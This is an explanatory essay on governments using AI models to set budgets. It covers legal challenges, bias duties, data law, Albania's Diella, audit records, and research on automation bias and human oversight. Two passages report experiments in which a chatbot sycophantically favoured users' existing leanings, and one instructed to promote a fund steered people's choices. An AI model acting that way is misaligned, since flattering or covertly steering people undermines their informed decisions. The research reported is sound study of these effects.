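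The courts will intervene if a minister goes beyond the law. In 1991 Tim Lankester, the accounting officer for overseas aid, objected to spending £234 million on the Pergau dam in Malaysia, which was an expensive way to produce electricity. Douglas Hurd, then Foreign Secretary, directed that the aid go ahead. Three years later the High Court ruled it unlawful, because the Act behind the aid budget allowed spending only on sound development. A ministerial direction protects the official but doesn't make unlawful spending lawful. The government still paid for the dam, using other money.

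One ground for challenging an AI-led decision would be that the minister had given the power away. Officials can usually act in a minister's name, as the senior civil servant Sam Jones did when signing the NHS directions. The courts accept this because the minister answers to Parliament for officials, who are people capable of considering a case. The courts probably would not extend the principle to software unless an Act allowed it. A 1998 Act lets a computer make decisions about benefits if an official is responsible for its operation, but that Act does not cover the NHS budget.

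In the Australian case *Pintarich* (2018), a tax official used a template to produce a letter that appeared to cancel most of the interest on a man's tax debt. Two of three federal judges ruled that there had been no decision, because nobody had gone through the mental process of making one. The third thought the law should adapt to automation. If British courts followed the majority, a payment that no person had considered might have no legal decision behind it. A minister who looked at every proposal but always followed the model could have a similar problem, because public bodies may adopt a policy but must stay willing to consider exceptions.

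The charity could also argue that the Chancellor had ignored something relevant. Ministers don't have to read every document, but they need to know the facts the law requires them to weigh and any that are obviously important. If a model's summary left out the cost of temporary accommodation and nobody corrected it, the court might find that the Chancellor had never considered it. A judge would be much less likely to intervene if the Chancellor had seen the figure and given it little weight.

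A lack of reasons is a weaker ground for legal challenge than people tend to expect. English law has no general duty to give reasons for public decisions, and how to split a budget between departments is one of the decisions least likely to attract such a duty. People have a stronger claim when a government cuts their individual support, as the Idaho ruling showed under American law.

The position changes when a public body consults people about its plans. In 2006 NICE restricted the use of several Alzheimer's drugs, relying partly on an economic model in a spreadsheet. It let Eisai, the company behind one of the drugs, read the spreadsheet but not rerun it with different inputs. In 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled this unfair, because Eisai could not properly test the model it was asked to comment on. A government that consulted on an AI-designed formula might therefore have to let councils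 run the model themselves. But ministers do not normally consult on how they divide money between departments, so they could avoid this duty in the £500 million case.

Winning in court would not necessarily restore the homes. A court normally cancels an unlawful decision and leaves the minister to decide again, and the minister may reach the same result but document it better. Judges also usually refuse to cancel a decision if the fault is highly unlikely to have made a substantial difference to the outcome.

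### The duty to check for bias

British public bodies must consider how their decisions affect equality between groups, including by race, sex, age and disability. The most important ruling on how this duty applies to software concerns South Wales Police, which had used facial recognition in public places to compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged this after cameras had probably scanned him while he was shopping and later at a protest.

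In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for Bridges, partly because the police had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. They had figures on people the system had matched with the list, but the system automatically deleted everyone else's faces, so nobody could compare error rates across all the people scanned. The manufacturer would not reveal its training data because this was commercially confidential. The judges understood its reasons but held that the police still had to satisfy themselves, directly or through independent checks, that the software was not biased. The judges did not find that it was biased.

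The same duty applies to financial decisions, so officials using a budget model should not rely on its supplier's assurances. They could give it pairs of bids that differed only in the age or ethnic make-up of the people they would help, and see whether its recommendations changed. That would not be enough for the £500 million, because even an unbiased comparison of bids could produce an unequal result. Lone mothers and Black families are over-represented among homeless households in England, while hospital patients tend to be old. Ministers would have to consider both facts, but the law would then let them go ahead.

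This duty has rarely obstructed a whole budget. In 2010 the Fawcett Society, a women's rights charity, asked the High Court to review that year's emergency Budget. The judge refused a full hearing, even though the government's lawyers had conceded gaps in its equality assessments.

### What AI and data law covers

Most law written specifically for automated decisions protects individuals. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based only on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises.

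Britain kept that rule after leaving the EU, then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have been able to automate more of these decisions if they tell the person affected, let them put their side and contest the result, and offer human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health and ethnicity. A decision counts as solely automated unless a human had a meaningful part in it, so adding a token signature does not exempt it from the rules.

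The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those that authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits and services, such as health care and housing assistance. Suppliers must manage risks, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. An amendment in 2026 postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. The Act does not bind UK authorities.

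| Decision | UK rules on automated decisions | EU high-risk list |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses someone a benefit, with no human involved | Apply | Applies |
| Software scores a housing applicant and an official decides | Apply only if the official's part is not meaningful | Usually applies |
| A model sets each region's share of health money | Do not normally apply | Does not normally apply |
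| A model moves £500 million from housing to hospitals | Do not normally apply | Does not normally apply |

It is sensible to start with individuals, because an error in one file can leave them without an income overnight. But the last two rows could affect far more people. None of the 2,300 households that missed out on a home because of the £500 million move would receive a refusal letter, and most would never know they had been next in line. Data law would still govern any personal records used in the model, but it would not give those households a right to challenge the model's output.

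Government policy goes a little further than the law. British departments are supposed to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, which could well include a budget model. Australia requires departments to publish statements about their use of AI. The Australian Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) transparency statement* says that AI does not make decisions there and is used only for workplace productivity. It names the chief information officer as accountable for following the government's AI policy, which is a much narrower job than answering for how money is spent.

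### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Rama promised that its tenders would be completely free of corruption. Choosing a firm to build a hospital differs from deciding whether to build one, but no other government had gone so far in claiming to give a machine public office.

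Legally, Diella seems to hold no office. It was not on the president's list of 16 cabinet members, and the constitution requires ministers to be human, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). The presidential decree instead gave Rama "the responsibility for the creation and functioning" of the virtual minister, in the translation quoted by Manila Bulletin's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025).

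Rama therefore answers for Diella politically, but it is unclear who would be liable for a bad contract. Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or enabled a fraud, and suggested the programmer. Rama replied that the government was handing over only the fast processing of data, not final decisions, as El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026) reports. A year later the government had not named anyone as legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition Democratic Party had taken the question to the Constitutional Court, according to El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*.

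So far there have been few decisions to answer for. Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on the government's website for public services. By that September it had handled 972,000 interactions and put its digital seal on 36,000 documents, according to its official profile on the Albanian Government website, which does not list procurement among its tasks. Shehu (2026) reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that it was still technically a chatbot in February 2026. In September the head of the procurement agency told investigative journalists that the tender project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished.

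Anila Bisha, the actor who provided Diella's face and voice, is suing for €1 million and claims to have agreed only to a website assistant. Prosecutors are investigating the state agency that built Diella for allegedly rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group. They have charged its director and deputy director, although nobody had been indicted by August, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The suspect tenders do not include Diella's development, and there is no sign that anyone used the system to commit fraud.

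If the allegations are true, an incorruptible chatbot would not have helped much, because the agency's managers control the software. Prosecutors can charge those managers, and a court can place them under house arrest, as happened to both officials in December 2025.

On 17 November 2026 Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside Diella (Kokonozi, 2026, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*). Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that the new model is meant to use AI to analyse risks and prepare documents, while Diella keeps a virtual file on each business. Rama now stresses that losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand (Albeu, *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*). That promise is more useful than a promise of incorruptibility, if the pages exist and show how the system reached its result.

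### What an auditor would need

The danger in Albania is that a secret system could make corruption less risky for those involved. Officials who rig a tender by hand need accomplices and may leave evidence. Kayser-Bril argues in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that someone could instead alter the software or its training data to favour certain bidders, without leaving a trace. Good records would not prevent this, but they would make it much easier to detect.

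For the £500 million recommendation, an auditor would need:

- the exact version of the model and its settings, with the date of each run;
- the data, documents and instructions that officials gave it;
- the objective and weights, and the name of whoever approved them;
- the results of every run, including the options that officials rejected;
- what the Chancellor saw, and any changes that officials or ministers made.

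The discarded runs matter because a model can give different answers to the same question, as DeepSeek did when researchers asked it to divide social budgets. If Treasury officials ran their model ten times and kept the result the Chancellor preferred, a record of that run alone would not show that they had chosen it from ten.

Suppliers update and withdraw models, so the model from 2027 might no longer be available by the time the Committee of Public Accounts held a hearing in 2029. Departments could require suppliers to keep old versions, or at least save enough of the inputs and outputs for auditors to see what happened. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) proposes writing this kind of traceability into contracts, so that people can reconstruct a decision and tell which parts came from the system and which from a person.

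A complete record may still not explain the result. An auditor can see how much each fact adds to a regression's estimate, but nobody can usefully read the thousands of trees that may make up a random forest. In a study of raising Australia's school leaving age, Rehill and Biddle (2023), in *Transparency Challenges in Policy Evaluation with Causal Machine Learning*, tried replacing a causal forest with a model simple enough to read, but the simpler model's errors were unacceptably large. They conclude that analysts sometimes have to decide whether a better estimate is worth the loss of transparency. They add that the public also needs to understand what the decision-maker did with the estimate, which access to the model would not reveal.

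Auditors can test a model even if they can't read it. They could raise the cost of hospital repairs by 10%, run the model again and see whether the £500 million still moved. This test requires a working copy of the model, as Eisai's did. Suppliers may resist, and some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a whole model would give it to competitors. But a department can let auditors test the model in confidence, and should refuse to buy one on any other terms. Otherwise it may take a lawsuit to see inside the model, as it did in Idaho.

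The National Audit Office could check whether the model followed ministers' instructions, but the law bars it from questioning the merits of policy objectives. If ministers had told the model to value a QALY at £70,000, auditors could confirm that it did so, but it would be up to Parliament to debate whether that was the right figure.

### Is human bargaining any easier to inspect?

A Treasury official might fairly object that nobody demands records like these from ministers. Cabinet discussions are confidential, and the papers normally reach the National Archives only after about 20 years. Freedom of information law lets departments withhold material about how they formed a policy. Nobody outside government can find out how many alternatives a Chancellor rejected, or whether a housing scheme survived because a colleague threatened to resign.

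The objection is largely right about records. A model whose use is logged could leave much better evidence than an unrecorded conversation between two ministers. In the American case, the one-line question about humanities grants left evidence of this kind. It would be odd to reject a model for being opaque and then settle the same £500 million in a private meeting with no notes.

MPs can ask a Chancellor questions that nobody thought of when the decision was made, and voters can remove the government if they dislike the answers. A model can also generate answers to new questions, often fluent ones, but wrong answers have no consequences for it. Complete records from the model would help MPs question the Chancellor, but would not give them anyone else to hold responsible.

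Publishing every run the next day could also discourage ministers from testing unpopular options, or lead them to do the real bargaining before anyone opened the software. A reasonable compromise would be to give auditors the complete log immediately, and to publish the chosen option, its main alternatives and the weights when the government announces the budget. Ministers should have to record why they accepted or changed the model's recommendation.

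## Does human approval keep the decision in human hands?

Governments that use AI in budgeting usually promise, as Russia's finance minister has, that a person will make the final decision. This keeps the decision human in law but guarantees less in practice. In experiments, people often follow AI advice when it is wrong and reject it when it is right. They also choose only among the options they are given. Officials do sometimes improve on the AI's advice, mostly when they have information the AI lacks and time to act on it.

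### Why people accept a machine's figure

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An official may approve a recommendation despite contrary evidence in the file, or miss a problem because the software did not flag it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research from aviation, medicine and the armed forces, which found that people skip checks most when they have a lot to think about. Language models may make this worse, because their fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible.

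Anchoring pulls people's estimates towards the first number they see, even an irrelevant one. In an experiment published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% among people who had seen the 10, and 45% among those who had seen the 65. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes anchoring as one of the most robust findings in research on human decisions. A model's budget figure could easily influence people more than the wheel did, since it is relevant to the decision. If the model's figure for hospital repairs is £500 million, an official who would have said £200 million may settle on £400 million and believe they have corrected it.

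Office routines can also limit how often officials overrule a model. Suppose an official has one 37.5-hour week to check a model's recommendations on 200 bids for housing grants. Reading all the bids, at ten minutes each, takes about 33 hours. The department requires a written justification whenever the official departs from the model, but not when the official follows it. Each justification takes two hours, so there is time to write only two. If the model got 20 bids wrong, at least 18 mistakes would go through, even if the official noticed every one.

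Officials also take a personal risk when they override the model. An official who rejects a scheme that would have succeeded has nobody else to blame, but one who approves a bad scheme can point to the model's recommendation.

### What happened when researchers tested people

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without properly defining it.

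Green concludes that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as the matches really were. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on White defendants with the same risk score. Green also argues that oversight rules can do harm by making a poor algorithm look safe and leaving junior staff to take the blame for its mistakes. Most of this evidence comes from decisions about individuals, made with older software, so it applies only loosely to a Treasury team with several weeks to consider a budget.

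People don't always defer to machines. In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave people a prediction about teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence, and said that either an algorithm or a human expert had made it. Members of the public were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. But with either source, they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from an ethnic minority that people often stereotype.

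The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no sign of automation bias or of this selective use of advice. The researchers think officials had become more careful after a recent scandal over the Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm to check childcare benefits. In a budget, selective use might mean that a minister who already thinks a city wastes money questions the model's proposal to fund it but readily approves a proposal to cut its funding.

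*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbot advice on 125 caseworkers from charities in Los Angeles. The caseworkers answered 45 difficult questions about the rules for food benefits. Some worked alone, and the rest saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers set the suggestions in advance to control how many were right.

| Share of the chatbot's suggestions that were correct | Caseworkers' accuracy |
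|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even the poor chatbots helped on average, because the questions were so hard. But on easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. Caseworkers also rejected good advice. On the hardest questions, they scored 22% alone and 65% with a chatbot that was always right, although copying its answers would have scored 100%. A person who checks a model's work can therefore add errors as well as remove them, and a department can't tell which happens more often without testing its own staff.

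The preliminary paper *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 813 managers who had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. Finance managers checked budgets, and personnel managers checked job descriptions. A score of 1 meant finding every error and raising no false alarms. Managers who believed an AI tool had written the documents averaged 0.48.

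Telling managers that the drafts came from an "AI employee" made little difference overall. But in firms that already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, it lowered the score from 0.44 to about 0.37, and managers took less of the responsibility. That is one argument against giving software the title of minister, as Albania did. Nearly all managers asked for a second review when it was free, but only 45% did when an unnecessary request would cost them money. In a ministry with several layers of approval, each reviewer might rely on the next.

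AI advice can also make people's decisions more alike. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that included redistributing money and supporting public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. The conversations still brought people's choices closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although most of the 249 experts whom the researchers surveyed had expected them to push people further apart. They also slightly improved accuracy on questions with a right answer.

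This helps an individual official who has misunderstood a problem. But if every department used the same chatbot, ministers might begin the spending review with fewer real disagreements, and nobody would argue for options the chatbot tended to play down.

### When people improve on the machine

In *Managing Intelligence*, AI advice improved health-insurance brokers' results by an average of $278 and narrowed the differences between brokers. Before they had the software, their inconsistent recommendations cost customers an average of $1,260. The brokers tended to accept its estimates of a patient's total costs but overrule it on which doctors a plan covered, which they knew more about.

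*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied staff in Allegheny County who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had given some families the wrong risk score. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records, which many people who review a model's output can't do.

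Managers at a company that supplied shops did worse when they gave in to pressure. Software recommended which products each shop should stock, and managers could override it. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* reports that 7% of their overrides for company-owned shops removed a recommended product, compared with 37% for independent shops, whose owners often wanted to stock less. Those removals made decisions worse, because many of the products would probably have sold. Managers' judgement was more useful when the model had little past data or conditions were uncertain.

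A Treasury official who knows that a hospital's building contractor has just gone bankrupt should overrule a model that lacks this information. An official who overrules it because an MP keeps telephoning is more like the managers who gave in to shop owners. The record of each override would be more useful if it distinguished between facts the model lacked and priorities ministers wanted to change.

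### Who wrote the question?

Before a model recommends a budget, someone decides what to ask it, which options it can consider and what counts as success. That person may shape the budget more than the minister who approves it.

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) shows how much an AI system's instructions can affect a decision even when a person makes the final choice. Participants chose between two virtual index funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees, so one was better for any amount invested. The researchers instructed a chatbot to promote one of the funds, chosen at random. Compared with people who received no advice, the share who chose the better fund was 23.6 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted that fund and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one. The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants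 knew that it came from their bank and that the bank had an interest in their choice.

A budget model can have a similar effect without promoting anything. Suppose the Chancellor wants to spend £500 million to relieve crowded hospitals. An official gives a model the health department's list of programmes and asks for the three packages that would free the most beds by March 2028. The figures in the table are invented, and the last row is an option the model never evaluated.

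| Package | Beds freed by March 2028 | Beds freed by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| A: reopen wards that need repairs | 900 | 900 |
| B: repairs and new scanners | 850 | 950 |
| C: repairs and rehabilitation wards | 800 | 1,000 |
| Left out: adapted homes for patients who are well enough to leave | 300 | 1,500 |

The Chancellor can choose between packages A, B and C, but all three leave out homes because the health department's list doesn't include housing. Few homes would be ready by the March 2028 deadline, so they would have been left out even if the list had included them. The official who chose the list and the date had therefore already chosen hospitals over homes, perhaps without noticing. An auditor could check every figure without finding a mistake, and a second model given the same question would probably produce much the same packages.

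Numbers in a prompt can also shift a language model's estimates, as experiments described in *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found. An official who writes "we expect repairs to cost about £400 million" may get spending packages built around that figure, and the Chancellor may then take those packages as independent support for it.

Economists distinguish between formal authority, the right to approve a decision, and real authority, which comes from having the information and taking the initiative. In 1978 Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal worked out how much power a proposer has when the other side can only accept or refuse. Suppose a minister wants to spend more than the amount that would apply after a refusal, and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. The minister will then accept any proposal up to:

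highest acceptable budget = 2 × preferred budget − budget after a refusal

If the Chancellor wants to spend £300 million on repairs but rejecting the proposal would leave only £100 million, the proposer can get £500 million approved, because £500 million and £100 million are equally far from what the Chancellor wants. The worse the alternative looks, the more the proposer can get. The Chancellor can normally weaken this power by asking for another package, but there may not be time in the last days before a Budget.

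Officials controlled ministers' options long before AI. In *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026), a former head of data science in Downing Street recalls seeing, more than once, "four blokes from the same school" write a policy there overnight for announcement in the morning. A model could have improved on that process by drafting the objections that people who had to carry out the policy might raise. It can also produce a fourth package, or a twentieth, in minutes, but only if somebody thinks to ask for one.

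### Safeguards and their costs

A simple safeguard is for officials to write down their own figure before they see the model's. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people think before they accepted AI advice. In one, people made a decision first and could change it after seeing the advice. Together, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations alone did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the methods that worked best, so busy officials might skip this step.

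Separate estimates also contain more information, because their errors can partly cancel out. Suppose the official's estimate and the model's are typically wrong by the same amount, *s*, and neither is consistently too high or too low. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

typical error of the average = s × √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

If the official's and the model's estimates are each typically wrong by £100 million and their errors are unrelated, the average is typically wrong by about £71 million. If the official sees the model's figure first and moves towards it, the correlation between their errors (ρ) might rise to 0.8. The average would then be wrong by about £95 million, hardly better than either estimate alone. *Human-AI Ensembles* (2023) argues that combining the two can help even when neither is clearly more accurate. However, officials need practice to make useful estimates,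 and may lose the skill if a model does most of the estimating each year.

Ministers could also ask for several drafts, each with a different aim, such as gaining the most QALYs, housing the most homeless families or helping the poorest tenth of households. If every draft funded hospital repairs, that choice would depend little on which aim ministers preferred, but if only one did, they would need to debate whether to put its aim first. Officials should run the models separately, because *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) finds that seeing earlier scores makes a model's own evaluations less independent.

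No one seems to have tested this approach on a real budget. Extra drafts are easy to produce, but somebody has to read them, and models trained on similar text may overlook the same things. It would be sensible to have one model look for what the others left out instead of writing another draft.

Publishing the rejected packages would let outsiders examine them too. RAND's *Governing at the Speed of Change* (2025) describes an imaginary county that uses AI to plan low-income housing. Residents who read the draft point out that it overlooks the area's many domestic workers, and the system then recommends more sites. This illustrates the idea but isn't evidence that it works. Publication would also give supporters of every losing project a list to campaign from, and landowners near a proposed hospital might raise their prices.

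Areas that stand to lose money could have a right to challenge the proposal. Green points out that a right to human review often comes too late, because people must request it after the decision has harmed them, and many lack the knowledge or money to do so. Councils would therefore need to see the reasons for the model's proposal before the money moved. Councils with more analysts would still make better use of the right, so the government could review the areas that stood to lose most without waiting for a challenge.

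In 2025 the Treasury had less than three months between setting the overall total and announcing departments' budgets, so an eight-week challenge period would have used up most of that time. If a challenge delayed £500 million of construction by a year and building costs rose by 3%, the money would lose about £15 million of buying power, and families would spend another year in temporary accommodation. The government could reduce the damage by releasing the undisputed money on time.

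A limit on yearly change, like the one NHS England applies to care boards, would slow the effects of a model's mistake even if nobody noticed it. If a model could move no more than 2% of the housing ministry's capital budget a year, or about £180 million, the £500 million transfer would take three years. That would give officials time to spot an error, but it would delay good changes just as much.

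Finally, officials can compare results with forecasts. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice began a £3.7 billion reform of probation, the supervision of offenders in the community. It ran no pilot and forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. Gilbert reports that the share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but reoffenders committed 22% more offences each. Ending private companies' probation contracts early cost £467 million. Data on reoffending took two years to arrive, so the ministry had little early warning. Departments that use a budget model should decide in advance which early signs would show that its forecasts were going wrong.

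The comparison should include people who work without the AI. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested a system that helped staff in Colorado write follow-up questions about claims for unemployment benefit. The questions were much better than those in past cases, and staff rated the system highly. But in a randomised trial, staff who used the system wrote questions no better and no faster than staff who worked without it. If the state had compared the system only with past cases, it could easily have credited the system with an improvement that staff also achieved on their own.

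Green would bar an agency from using an algorithm until it had published evidence that the algorithm improves decisions and that the planned human oversight works, and the public had reviewed and approved the case. This would add months at the start, but not to every later budget. A finance ministry could gather some of the evidence by planting errors in a practice budget and leaving out an obvious option, then giving reviewers as much time as they would have for a real one. If they missed most of the errors or didn't ask about the missing option, the ministry would have to change the review before relying on it.
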